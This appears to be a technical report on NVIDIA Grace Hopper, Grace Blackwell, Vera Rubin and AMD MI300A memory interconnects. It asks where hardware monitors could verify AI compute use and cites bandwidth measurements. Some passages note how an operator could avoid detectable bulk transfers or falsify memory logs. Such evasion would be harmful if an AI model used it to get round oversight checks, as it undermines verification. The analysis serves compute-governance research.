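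Offloading has benefits even when GPUs are not scarce. *SuperOffload* trained models of up to 25 billion weights on one superchip, seven times the limit for GPU memory alone. It ran up to 2.5 times as fast as earlier offloading software and was up to 67% faster than training entirely on the GPU, partly because the freed HBM left room for larger batches.

CPU memory can also hold the weights. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) streams them to the GPU one layer at a time and sends the gradients back, so the GPU holds very little between layers. This method trained a model with 7 billion weights on texts of 512,000 tokens using one GH200. The GPU must load each weight once per pass however much text it processes, while the arithmetic grows with the number of tokens, so streaming is more efficient with larger batches. Lian and colleagues calculated that at 450 GB/s, a batch needs at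 least four sequences of 1,024 tokens before computation takes up more than 60% of the combined time for computing and loading.

When a model answers users, the memory problem is often the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so that it doesn't recompute them for each new one. In a 13-billion-weight model described by Xu and colleagues, the cache takes 800 KB per token, or 1.6 GB for a single conversation of 2,048 tokens. Their system, *Pie*, keeps part of the cache in CPU memory. Because a model uses its layers in a fixed order, *Pie* can fetch the cache for a later layer while the GPU computes the current one, and move out the cache of a layer that has just finished. If the swaps take no longer in total than the computation, the GPU never has to wait. *Pie* served up to 1.9 times as many requests as vLLM, a widely used serving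 program.

Attention caches also cross the link. Nvidia recommends moving a conversation's cache to CPU memory while the user is reading or typing, and reports that GH200 then produces the first token of the next answer up to twice as fast as an H100 on PCIe. This traffic comes in bursts that depend on when users reply.

Other systems leave the cache in HBM and make room for it by moving weights. *Oneiros* (2025) found that on GH200, loading weights over the link was faster than having the CPU compute part of the attention. *C2CServe* (2026) keeps the weights of many models in CPU memory and lets GPU kernels read them there without copying them to HBM.

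*BOOST* reads from both memories at once. On GH200 the link supplies about a tenth of HBM's bandwidth, so after every ten 2 MB pages of a model's weights in HBM, *BOOST* puts the next page in CPU memory. Reads from both memories then finish at about the same time. Copying the CPU's share to HBM first would waste HBM bandwidth, because each byte would have to be written there and then read back. With the same number of users, *BOOST* cut the time per token by 4.3% compared with using HBM alone. With as many users as the larger memory allowed, it raised throughput by 31% on average, mostly because of the extra capacity.

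For a model with 70 GB of weights, about 6.4 GB would sit in CPU memory and cross the link each time the GPU generated the next token for its batch of users. A monitor on the link would receive cache lines from every eleventh page of the weights, mixed with pieces of attention cache. The other ten-elevenths of the weights would never cross the link after the model had loaded. *BOOST* needed about 800 lines of changes to vLLM and none to the GPU kernels, so an operator could adopt this pattern without much effort.

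### The connections that leave the module

NVLink-C2C stays inside the module. Everything else that enters or leaves does so through the connections below.

| Connection | Attaches to | What it carries | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, up to four groups of 16 lanes | Grace CPU | Traffic to network cards, storage and other devices | 64 GB/s each way per group |
| PCIe, two groups of 2 lanes | Grace CPU | Traffic to miscellaneous devices | Not given |
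| NVLink, 18 links | Hopper GPU | Data between GPUs, and their access to memory on other superchips | 450 GB/s each way in total |
| Coherent NVLink, up to 12 lanes | Grace CPU | Memory traffic between CPUs | Not given |
| Management | Unclear | Health and performance readings, at least | Not given |
| Power | Both | Electricity for the CPU, the GPU and memory | 450 to 1,000 watts |

Most of the PCIe and CPU-link details come from Evans's slides. On GH200 the PCIe lanes attach to Grace, so network data for HBM can no longer go straight from the NIC to the GPU and has to pass through the CPU chip and over NVLink-C2C. Nvidia's technical blog lists a PCIe interface among Hopper's own features, but its diagram of the module shows no separate external connection for that interface. Anyone relying on the diagram would want to check on an actual board that the interface is unconnected.

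An inspector who relied on the operating system's device list could mistake the coherent link for an ordinary PCIe connection, because the GPU appears there as a PCI-like device. Inside a virtual machine, Agrawal's driver also emulates the PCI registers that describe the GPU's memory. Linux has included this driver since version 6.9, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations*.

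NVLink connects to the GPU, so one GPU can read another's HBM without going through Grace. Nvidia's switches can join up to 256 superchips this way. A GPU can also reach the CPU memory of another superchip. Its request travels over NVLink to that superchip's GPU, then over NVLink-C2C to the CPU. Some traffic on a superchip's coherent NVLink-C2C link may therefore belong to a job on a different superchip. On Alps, copies from another superchip's CPU memory reached 84 GB/s, compared with 420 GB/s from local CPU memory.

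The four superchips in an Alps node are connected through both their GPUs and their CPUs. Each GPU divides its 18 NVLink connections equally among the other three, which gives 150 GB/s each way per pair. The CPUs have their own coherent connections to one another, and Khalilov and colleagues measured 62 to 71 GB/s when CPUs copied data between their memories. Each superchip also has its own NIC, with a 200-gigabit (25 GB/s) port to the rest of the supercomputer. The NIC uses 32 PCIe lanes. This fits Evans's description, in which the CPU link shares its lanes with two of the four large PCIe groups and leaves the other two free.

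Not every machine uses all of the module's external connections. In *What 2x GH200 delivers*, the blogger dnhkng tested a workstation with two superchips whose GPUs could not directly access each other's memory, so data between them had to go through the CPUs. An inspector would therefore need a map of the particular server's connections as well as the module's.

The management connection is the least documented. Servers normally contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the machine on and off, read its sensors and update its firmware. In Nvidia's architecture paper, the controller appears only as a source of performance and health data. Evans's slides label the two small PCIe groups "for misc", and one of them might serve the controller, but that is a guess. The connection's bandwidth is probably tiny compared with NVLink's, but it still matters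 for monitoring because the controller can replace firmware.

The power supply isn't designed to carry data, but the current drawn shows how hard the chips are working. Petrie and Aarne's prototype uses this signal on a separate accelerator. On GH200, the CPU, GPU and memory share one power budget, and the module can shift power between the CPU and GPU. A meter at the module's input would measure the total, so distinguishing a busy GPU from a busy CPU would require another method.

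## What did Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin change?

A GH200 module has one CPU and one GPU. Grace Blackwell, the next generation, attaches two GPUs to each Grace CPU and joins 72 GPUs in one rack, where each can read the others' memory. Data can also enter this larger unit by more paths. In GB300, the newer version of Grace Blackwell, network data can reach a GPU without crossing the coherent link.

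### From one module to a rack

The first Grace Blackwell superchip, GB200, contains one Grace CPU and two B200 GPUs. The CPU is the same as in GH200, and the two GPUs have 372 GB of HBM in total, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* rates NVLink-C2C at 900 GB/s, the same as in GH200.

With two GPUs per CPU, that rating probably applies to both GPUs together rather than to each. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a conference talk by an NVIDIA engineer, shows two C2C ports on each Grace, one for each GPU. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 1.8 TB/s per superchip and 65 TB/s for a rack of 36 superchips, so the two GPUs in a superchip must share the 1.8 TB/s. If GB200 is rated the same way, each GPU has 225 GB/s each way to the CPU, half of what the Hopper GPU has in GH200. A monitor in the coherent link would then have to cover two of these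 slower connections per superchip.

Each compute tray, a flat server that slides into the rack, holds two superchips. The NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total, and 9 switch trays, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*. Each switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, which describes the GB300 version of the rack. These connections give each GPU 1,800 GB/s of bandwidth, counting both directions, and the whole rack 130 TB/s.

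All 18 NVLink connections lead out of the tray, so even two GPUs on the same superchip exchange NVLink data through a switch tray. A GPU can spread one large transfer over every switch chip, so a monitor in the switches would have to combine the traffic from all 18 chips.

Nvidia also uses "coherent" for the whole rack. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* calls the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack a single coherent accelerator, but it explains coherent memory only for a CPU and the GPUs attached to it by NVLink-C2C. For the rack, it says that software can treat the GPUs as one large accelerator, which doesn't require hardware to keep every cache in the rack in agreement.

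### Routes through a GB200 compute tray

The wiring diagram of the tray in Norton's talk shows three groups of sixteen PCIe lanes on each Grace. Two lead to ConnectX-7 NICs, which carry traffic between racks at 400 gigabits a second (50 GB/s) each. The third leads to a BlueField-3, a network card with its own CPU cores, which Nvidia uses for storage, management and outside users. A direct link of about 150 GB/s connects the two Graces in a tray.

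Data can therefore reach a GPU's HBM by several routes.

| Where the data comes from | Route to the GPU's HBM | Does it cross the GPU's NVLink-C2C link? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the GPU's own Grace CPU | NVLink-C2C | Yes |
| Memory of the other Grace CPU in the tray | CPU-to-CPU link, Grace, NVLink-C2C | Yes |
| Another GPU in the rack | NVLink, one switch chip, NVLink | No |
| A GPU in another rack | ConnectX-7, PCIe, Grace, NVLink-C2C | Yes |
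| Storage or outside users | BlueField-3, PCIe, Grace, NVLink-C2C | Yes |

In GB200, a monitor on the coherent links would catch all data entering the rack, at the superchip where it arrives, but would miss what the GPUs then pass to one another over NVLink. In a 72-GPU rack, this traffic between GPUs is likely to be most of the traffic in a training run, because developers divide models so that the GPUs that exchange the most data share the fastest links.

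The diagram also shows a sixteen-lane PCIe port on each Blackwell GPU. The three large PCIe groups on Grace match its three network cards, so the GPU's port appears to be unconnected. GB300 uses that port.

Norton's diagram also clarifies part of the management connection, which was poorly documented on GH200. It shows the baseboard management controller behind a small third-generation PCIe switch, which connects to one of the two Graces by a single lane. The controller also has its own network port. For its DGX version of the tray, Nvidia lists one management port for this controller and two more for separate controllers on the BlueField cards. Anyone sealing a tray would have to account for all three ports, although each carries only one gigabit a second.

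### GB300 connects the network to the GPU

GB300 keeps the Grace CPU but replaces the ConnectX-7 NIC with the ConnectX-8, which runs at 800 gigabits a second, or 100 GB/s. NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* explains that Grace supports only fifth-generation PCIe, which would limit the ConnectX-8 to 400 gigabits a second. The Blackwell GPU supports sixth-generation PCIe, which is twice as fast.

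Sending everything through Grace would also use bandwidth on the coherent link. Two ConnectX-8 NICs at full speed would take 200 of the superchip's 450 GB/s in each direction, leaving just over half for the CPU's own traffic with the GPUs. In GB200, the equivalent figure is 100 GB/s.

Nvidia's solution was to attach the NIC to both processors. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025), presented at the same conference, describes a 48-lane PCIe switch inside the ConnectX-8 and lists saving NVLink-C2C bandwidth as one benefit. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems*, sixteen fifth-generation lanes go to Grace, sixteen sixth-generation lanes to the GPU and four to a solid-state drive.

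The NIC appears to software as two devices in separate PCIe trees (a tree is a set of devices below one root). The ordinary network device is in the tree below Grace, while a "data direct" function in the other tree connects to the GPU and bypasses the CPU.

According to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*, the second function, data-direct, exists so that the NIC can reach the GPU without Address Translation Services (ATS). Direct transfers between two PCIe devices typically depend on ATS, which Grace doesn't support on PCIe. The GPU uses ATS over NVLink-C2C, so the restriction presumably applies only to devices on Grace's PCIe ports.

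A message from another rack then takes this path:

1. Drivers on Grace prepare the transfer. Nvidia's list of required software includes a suitable Linux kernel, a GPU driver and drivers for the NIC, so the CPU still has a part in the setup.
2. The message arrives at the ConnectX-8.
3. The NIC writes it across the sixth-generation PCIe lanes into HBM.
4. Software tells the GPU that the data is ready, and a kernel uses it.

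Most of the data never passes through Grace or NVLink-C2C. A monitor on that link therefore loses an advantage it had in GH200 and GB200, where network data had to cross the link to reach the GPU. In GB300, it could follow a job's kernels but miss the gradients and intermediate results arriving from other racks. The counting scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketched depends on those exchanges.

The switch inside the NIC has physical connections to the CPU, the GPU and a drive, so the hardware contains a path between Grace and the GPU that bypasses NVLink-C2C. The path's existence doesn't prove that Grace can send kernels or commands over it, and the two separate PCIe trees may prevent that. But firmware and configuration determine what a PCIe switch forwards, so an inspector who wanted commands to reach the GPU only through the coherent link would have to verify both.

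The NIC model is a better guide than the superchip's name to which arrangement a machine has. Nvidia's driver requirements for the data-direct function list GB200 as well as GB300, so some GB200 systems apparently use the newer NIC.

### One address space, very different speeds

The two memories still differ in speed, even though they share addresses. Graddon and colleagues, whose October 2026 tests supplied the GB200 speeds quoted earlier, also tested GH200. In each test, they put data in a known place or state and then timed a simple kernel working on it. Their GB200 machine had two superchips, but they used only one GPU, so no other GPU competed for the link. They reported the median of 25 runs on GB200 and 30 on GH200, after warm-up runs.

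| State of the data | GB200 | GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| In HBM | 3,963 GB/s | 3,165 GB/s |
| In CPU memory, accessed over the link | 304 GB/s | 345 GB/s |
| Managed memory that the CPU has just written | 14.1 GB/s | 9.9 GB/s |
| Managed memory moved to HBM beforehand (prefetched) | 4,606 GB/s | 3,121 GB/s |
| Managed memory that the GPU has already used | 4,504 GB/s | 3,105 GB/s |
| Prefetched, with data at 125% of GPU memory | 968 GB/s | 424 GB/s |
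| Already used, with data at 125% of GPU memory | 1,214 GB/s | 453 GB/s |

The first two rows use a gigabyte of data and a kernel that reads two arrays and writes a third. The next three use 256 MB and a different kernel, so prefetched data appears faster than data placed in HBM from the start. With the second kernel, data placed in HBM from the start reached 4,582 GB/s, about the same as prefetched data.

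GB200 is faster than GH200 in every row except the one for CPU memory, where it is 12% slower. Graddon and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but sharing the CPU link between two GPUs would explain it. In that test, reads towards the GPU made up two-thirds of the traffic, or about 203 GB/s. In a separate test, the GPU took 5.12 milliseconds for each pass over a gibibyte of CPU memory, or about 210 GB/s. Explicit copies to the GPU reached 211 GB/s. All three figures are just below the 225 GB/s that each GPU would have in each direction if the two shared the rated 900 GB/s equally.

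The copy figure is the least reliable of the three. The same test reached only 130 GB/s on GH200, where other researchers had measured 375 to 420 GB/s, so the program's copy method probably limited the result. GB200's apparent improvement over GH200 in copy speed is therefore hard to credit to the hardware.

The gap between the two memories is probably wider than the table shows. Nvidia rates the HBM of each B200 at 8 TB/s, about twice what the first test reached, so a better-tuned kernel should run faster on data in HBM. It would gain little on data in CPU memory, where the link seems to limit speed.

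On GB200, bandwidth for prefetched data stayed at about 4,700 GB/s until the data filled 90% of the GPU's memory. At 105%, it had halved to 2,385 GB/s because the driver was evicting pages to CPU memory and bringing them back. This would appear on the link as a steady exchange of pages. Graddon and colleagues inferred this movement from timings where they lacked access to the hardware counters, so the volume of link traffic remains unmeasured.

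Hinting to the driver that managed memory belonged in HBM left the speed at 14.4 GB/s, because the pages still moved only when the kernel touched them. Hinting that the GPU would access the data raised the speed to 272 GB/s. That is close to the speed of direct access to CPU memory, so the GPU was probably reading the pages in place. A single line of setup code can therefore determine whether the same kernel produces page migrations or a stream of cache lines.

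### When copying is worth the trouble

Many programs alternate between the processors. The CPU updates some data, the GPU works on it several times, and the CPU updates it again. Graddon and colleagues timed this with a gibibyte of data and found that a simple formula fits:

T = F + R × G

Here T is the total time, F is the fixed cost of the CPU's update and the handover, R is the number of passes the GPU makes over the data, and G is the time per pass. They set F from the one-pass case and used the formula to predict T for 2 to 32 passes. The largest error was under 3%.

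| Method | Fixed cost (F) | Each GPU pass (G) | Measured total for 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit copy to HBM | 60.1 ms | 0.42 ms | 73.3 ms |
| Direct access to CPU memory | 55.1 ms | 5.12 ms | 218.7 ms |
| Managed memory, prefetched | 79.4 ms | 0.49 ms | 92.6 ms |
| Managed memory, default | 271.7 ms | 0.42 ms | 284.4 ms |

With a single pass, copying and direct access take almost the same time, 60.5 and 60.2 milliseconds. From the second pass on, copying is faster. At 32 passes, direct access takes three times as long and sends the data over the link up to 32 times, while copying sends it once.

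These results suggest that an operator could use direct access to avoid the recognisable bulk copies that would help a monitor, without slowing the job, if the GPU uses the data only once, as with a batch of training text. Direct access would severely slow the job for weights that the GPU reads thousands of times. Operators therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to move weights to HBM in bulk, as long as they fit, and a monitor should be able to detect that transfer.

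### Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin keeps the layout of one CPU and two GPUs, with 36 superchips to a rack. The Vera CPU has 88 cores designed by Nvidia and up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X at 1.2 TB/s, according to Aubrey. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, the next generation of stacked memory. NVLink-C2C bandwidth doubles to 1.8 TB/s per superchip, or 900 GB/s each way.

Some of the other figures have fallen since the launch. Aubrey gives 22 TB/s of HBM bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, while NVIDIA now lists 19.2 and 3 TB/s. The rack's total NVLink bandwidth has dropped from 260 to 216 TB/s, but the NVLink-C2C rating has not changed.

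Which chip the NICs attach to is less clear than in the earlier machines. According to NVIDIA, a rack has 144 ConnectX-9 NICs, each running at 800 gigabits a second, and 18 BlueField-4 cards. Each GPU therefore has two NICs, with a combined 200 GB/s each way. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 4*, an unofficial Korean-language write-up from valley.town, reports that both connect to the Vera CPU over sixth-generation PCIe. Aubrey describes the NICs but doesn't name the chip.

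Two of Aubrey's specifications make the Korean account plausible. Vera supports sixth-generation PCIe, so the bottleneck that led Nvidia to bypass Grace is gone. The Rubin GPU's own PCIe interface carries 128 GB/s each way, which is too little for two NICs at full speed. A design could still use both routes.

If the NICs do attach only to Vera, data from other racks once again has to cross NVLink-C2C. This data could use up to 400 of the link's 900 GB/s in each direction. A monitor there would regain access to the network traffic that it misses in GB300, but it would have to work at twice the speed. The traffic may also be unreadable, because Nvidia has extended confidential computing across the whole rack.

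The table compares the three generations, with Grace Blackwell in its two versions. Bandwidths add both directions for NVLink-C2C and NVLink.

| | GH200 | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs and GPUs per superchip | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| NVLink-C2C per superchip | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| HBM per GPU | 96 or 144 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
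| HBM bandwidth per GPU | 4 or 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink per GPU | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
| NICs for traffic between racks, per GPU | Depends on the server | One at 400 Gb/s | One at 800 Gb/s | Two at 800 Gb/s |
| NICs attach to | CPU | CPU, with ConnectX-7 | CPU and GPU | Probably CPU |

With each generation, the link to CPU memory has become slower relative to the GPU's own HBM. On the GH200 with 96 GB of HBM, the link ran at about 11% of HBM's speed. If the two GPUs share the link equally, the figure is 2.8% for each GPU in GB200 and 2.3% in Vera Rubin. The coherent link's bandwidth has doubled, but HBM's has grown faster, so programmers have more reason than before to place data carefully and move it in advance.

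On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks had shipped, and it names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the companies running them. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the $20 billion came in the product's first quarter of sales. That is a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, so most of that revenue still came from other products. Data centres will contain a mixture of designs for years, and a monitor built for the connections of one would not necessarily cover another.

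Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs without the superchip. According to Nvidia, its HGX Rubin NVL8 connects eight of them by NVLink and works with either Vera or x86 CPUs. With x86 CPUs, the host link is presumably PCIe, so a monitor could be placed in the same position as in a conventional server.

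## What is left to monitor when AMD's MI300A puts everything in one package?

AMD's MI300A, which AMD calls an accelerated processing unit (APU), puts the CPU, the GPU and one shared memory into a single package that fits one socket. It has no link between CPU and GPU chips like those in Nvidia's Grace Hopper, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin superchips, and AMD lists the CPU-to-GPU communication link among the components that the design eliminates. A separate monitoring device therefore can't sit between the two processors and has to rely on the traffic that leaves the package and whatever the machine's own software records.

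### Inside the package

An MI300A has six GPU dies, with 228 processing units in total, and three CPU dies, with eight cores each. These nine dies sit on top of four input-output dies (IODs), which contain the wiring between processors and memory. Three of the IODs carry two GPU dies each, and the fourth carries all three CPU dies. Eight stacks of HBM beside the IODs hold 128 GB and deliver up to 5.3 TB/s. The IODs also contain the Infinity Cache, 256 MB of fast memory that the CPU and GPU share, with a peak bandwidth of 17.2 TB/s. Infinity Fabric, AMD's interconnect, runs through all four IODs.

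*Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues at AMD, 2024) reports that the processor dies attach to the IODs by hybrid bonding, which directly fuses metal pads on the two dies, with contacts 9 micrometres apart. The IODs and the HBM stacks rest on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon with wiring in it, and the connections between neighbouring IODs carry several terabytes a second. There is no slot, cable or stretch of circuit board between these parts that anyone could interrupt.

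AMD had wanted a package like the MI300A for Frontier, an earlier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the packaging technology was not ready. Frontier's nodes instead have one CPU and four GPUs in separate packages. AMD rates the coherent link between a CPU and a GPU of that generation at 144 GB/s. That link runs across a circuit board, whereas the MI300A, one generation later, has the connection inside the package.

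### Two requests to the same memory

Suppose that a CPU core reads a variable X.

1. The core checks its own two caches, then the 32 MB cache that it shares with the other seven cores on its die.
2. If none of them has X, the request goes down through the bonded contacts into the IOD underneath.
3. The address determines which HBM stack to use. Each 4 KB of consecutive addresses belongs to one stack, and the next 4 KB belongs to another. If the stack is beside a different IOD, the request first crosses to that IOD.
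4. The request reaches one of 128 memory channels, each with its own 2 MB slice of the Infinity Cache. If the slice has X, the reply comes from there. Otherwise it comes from HBM.

A GPU thread that reads X checks the small L1 cache in its processing unit, then the 4 MB L2 cache on its die. The request then goes down into the IOD underneath and follows steps 3 and 4 to the same memory channel. The two requests start on different dies, but neither uses a wire outside the package.

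Both processors have private caches, so the MI300A still needs cache coherence. The fabric tracks which caches hold a line and finds the newest copy. As on Grace Hopper, the hardware keeps the GPU's L2 caches up to date, but programs must synchronise explicitly to get fresh data into L1.

Commands take the same route. To start a kernel, a program on the CPU writes a packet into a queue in the shared memory. Each GPU die has its own dispatch circuits, which read the packet, work out that die's share of the threads and start them. When all six dies have finished, one of them signals completion to the program.

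These packets would be fairly easy to monitor if a device could read them. Their format is a published standard, and each packet describes a whole task, including which kernel to run, how many groups to run it in and how many threads each group has. Yan and colleagues needed a modified driver and several address translations to recover Nvidia's commands. The MI300A's queue is better documented, but the program writes the packet and the GPU reads it inside the same package.

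### What Wahlgren and colleagues measured

Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed independent tests, described in *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*. Their machine had four packages, but they ran each test on only one.

The latency test followed a chain of pointers through blocks of memory from 1 KiB to 4 GiB. A read from HBM took about 240 nanoseconds on the CPU and 333 to 350 nanoseconds on the GPU. When the block fitted in the Infinity Cache, a GPU read took 205 to 218 nanoseconds.

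Bandwidth depended heavily on how the program allocated memory. The GPU reached 3.5 to 3.6 TB/s with hipMalloc, AMD's counterpart to cudaMalloc, but only 1.8 to 1.9 TB/s with ordinary malloc. Memory from hipMalloc is in longer contiguous blocks, so the GPU looks up fewer address translations. The CPU never exceeded 208 GB/s, about 4% of the HBM's peak. An interlock on the GPU's path to memory would therefore have to handle 3.6 TB/s, eight times the one-way rating of Grace Hopper's coherent link.

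The coherence test had CPU and GPU threads add to randomly chosen counters in a shared array. With about a thousand counters, the threads often collided. Once at least 3,328 GPU threads were running, the CPU worked at 11–25% of the speed it reached alone, and the GPU lost up to 21% of its speed. With about a million counters, collisions were rare and the GPU ran at nearly full speed. On Grace Hopper, this contention would send invalidation messages over NVLink-C2C, where a monitor could at least count them, but on the MI300A the only sign outside the package might be a change in power draw.

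Wahlgren and colleagues also converted six programs from Rodinia, a standard collection of GPU benchmarks. One version of each program copied data between separate CPU and GPU buffers, and the other used a single buffer.

Four of the six programs needed 10–44% less memory at their peak because they no longer kept two copies of the same data. The other two needed as much as before. One reached its peak while the CPU was still loading files, and the other still needed two buffers so that both processors could work at once.

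Running times were mostly the same or better. A program that trains a small neural network finished 19% sooner. In an image-compression program, the main computing phase shrank by 86%, but the total time hardly changed because most of it was spent reading and writing files. The nearest-neighbour search ran slower because its data was in memory that the GPU had not yet mapped, and the resulting page faults greatly lengthened its computing phase. Wahlgren and colleagues expect that reserving the memory differently would fix this.

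Six small benchmarks provide little evidence about large AI models, but they show that an operator can remove the copies without a general loss of speed, and often save memory. Older programs that still copy data also run on the MI300A. Their copies stay inside the package, moving from one part of the HBM to another, usually at 58 GB/s with the default copy circuits.

### Two page tables and what software can learn from them

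The MI300A's CPU and GPU share physical memory but have separate page tables. On Grace Hopper, the GPU can use the CPU's page table as well as its own. The MI300A's GPU can read only its own, so the Linux kernel's heterogeneous memory management copies entries from the CPU's page table to the GPU's and keeps the two in sync.

If a GPU thread is the first to use a page that malloc has reserved, the GPU finds no entry in its page table. By default, the GPU kernel stops with an error. If the XNACK setting is on, the GPU waits and retries while the operating system assigns physical memory to the page and updates both the CPU and GPU page tables. Wahlgren and colleagues measured a delay of about 18 microseconds, or 16 if the CPU had already used the page and only the GPU's entry was missing.

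AMD's documentation describes the GPU driver as a client of the operating system's memory manager, which controls all allocations. Software in the operating system can therefore record which pages the GPU can reach, when it gained access and which program they belong to. These records would give a monitor some of the context that raw traffic on a coherent link lacks.

The log records only permissions, though, so once an entry exists, the GPU can read the page a million times without causing another event. A program that reserves one large pool with hipMalloc at the start, as AI frameworks commonly do, would leave little in the log except the size of the pool. The machine's owner could also falsify the log. The standard tools are incomplete too. Wahlgren and colleagues found that AMD's memory counters include only memory from hipMalloc, while Linux's per-process counters omit it.

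A device outside the package cannot read either table unless something inside provides access. DMA could provide it, since network cards already need to read and write HBM. With the operating system's permission, a monitoring card could copy the tables, the command queues and the data from one memory. But copying 128 GB over sixteen fifth-generation PCIe lanes takes about two seconds. In that time, the GPU could read the whole memory more than 50 times at the speed that Wahlgren and colleagues measured. The card's copy would therefore mix parts of the machine's state from different moments, and the card would depend on components in the package to return accurate data.

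### El Capitan's four-package nodes

The best-known MI300A machine is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. LLNL says it has 11,520 nodes with four packages each, or 46,080 in all. Each node has 512 GB of memory, all of it HBM.

Eight groups of sixteen lanes lead out of each package. Four can carry only Infinity Fabric, and the other four can carry either Infinity Fabric or PCIe. In a four-package node, each package uses six groups to connect to the other three packages, two for each. These links are rated at 128 GB/s each way per pair of packages, and any processor in the node can use them to read any of the node's memory directly.

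*Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, 2025) measured traffic between MI300A packages. A kernel running on one package and accessing arrays in another's memory reached 103 to 104 GB/s with each of the three neighbours, 81% of the rated speed. Explicit copies with AMD's hipMemcpy command reached 90 GB/s, while a single CPU thread copying the data reached less than 20 GB/s. Latency was roughly twice as high for another package's memory as for local memory, rising from 346 to 690 nanoseconds for the GPU and from 240 to 500 for the CPU.

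| Connection | Where it runs | Rated speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors to HBM | Inside the package | 5.3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s for the GPU, 208 GB/s for the CPU |
| Infinity Fabric | Between each pair of packages | 128 GB/s each way | 103–104 GB/s |
| PCIe to the NIC | From every package | 50 GB/s each way | Not given |
| PCIe to nearby storage | From one package per node | 8 GB/s each way | Not given |

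A monitor could be placed on the links between packages, because they cross a circuit board, but these links rarely connect a GPU to the CPU that controls it. If one program on one CPU drove all four GPUs, its launch packets for the other three would presumably cross these links. But scientific programs often run a separate process for each GPU, and each process can launch its work from the CPU in the same package. A monitor between packages would then capture the data that the GPUs exchange but not the instructions, and it would capture nothing from a job that fits in one package.

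In the MI300A, PCIe only connects the combined processor to devices outside the package. Each package has its own NIC, whose port to the rest of the supercomputer runs at 200 gigabits a second, or 25 GB/s. Storage has a separate connection. According to *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Guide* (Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues, 2026), cables run directly from the compute blades to storage units called Rabbits, which have sixteen solid-state drives and their own CPU. Training data could enter a node this way without passing through its NICs, so a monitor on the external connections would have to cover five PCIe connections per node, four to NICs and one to storage. AMD's diagram of a typical four-package node also includes USB and SPI, a slow serial connection that often leads to firmware chips.

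An inspector who counts MI300A GPUs through software could get the wrong number. Pankajakshan and colleagues describe a setting that makes a node's four GPUs appear as 12 or 24.

### One memory or two

In both Grace Hopper and the MI300A, the caches are coherent and the CPU and GPU can work on the same data without an explicit copy. The two designs differ in what lies between the processors.

| | Grace Hopper | MI300A |
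|---|---|---|
| Physical memory | Two: LPDDR5X for the CPU and HBM for the GPU | One: HBM for both |
| Path between CPU and GPU | NVLink-C2C, between two chips on a module | Infinity Fabric, within one package |
| Moving data from CPU memory to GPU memory | By copy, page migration or individual cache lines, always over the link | Not needed |
| When the data exceeds the HBM | It can go to the CPU's memory, up to 480 GB | It has to leave the package |

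A monitor on NVLink-C2C has to handle high speeds and unfamiliar traffic, but it has a link to watch. The MI300A has no such link, so it fails the first of the five conditions for inserting a monitor, which is a gap between the two ends. Better access to the protocol or the encryption keys would not change that.

The last row of the table partly compensates for this. The 25-billion-weight model that *SuperOffload* trained on one GH200 takes 400 GB at 16 bytes per weight, most of it in CPU memory. An MI300A has no second memory for the data that doesn't fit, so the job would probably occupy all four packages of an El Capitan node and exchange data between them throughout. Large training runs therefore send data outside the package, even though their commands stay inside.

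### How much AI runs on the MI300A

AMD markets the MI300A for both AI and scientific computing, but most of its buyers have been scientific. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI300X Architecture at Hot Chips 2024* (2024) reported that the MI300A had mostly gone into supercomputers, while the related MI300X seemed to bring in most of the line's revenue of more than $4 billion that year. The MI300X uses the same IODs but replaces the three CPU dies with two more GPU dies. It has 192 GB of HBM and connects to a separate CPU over sixteen PCIe lanes, so AMD's main AI product of that generation kept the conventional host link. Smith and colleagues likewise tested scientific programs on the MI300A and the language model Llama 2 on the MI300X.

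El Capitan mainly simulates the US nuclear stockpile. Its user guide also covers tools for running PyTorch across many nodes, so it evidently runs some AI work, but LLNL gives no figure for AI's share of the work.

The hardware could do much more. AMD rates each package at 981 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about the same as an H100, and El Capitan has nearly three times as many packages as Meta's Llama 3 run had GPUs. LLNL's total for the machine works out to less, about 396 trillion operations a second per package. An agreement between states on large training runs might well have to include government machines of this size. El Capitan is on a classified network, which would make outside inspection difficult whatever the chip's design.

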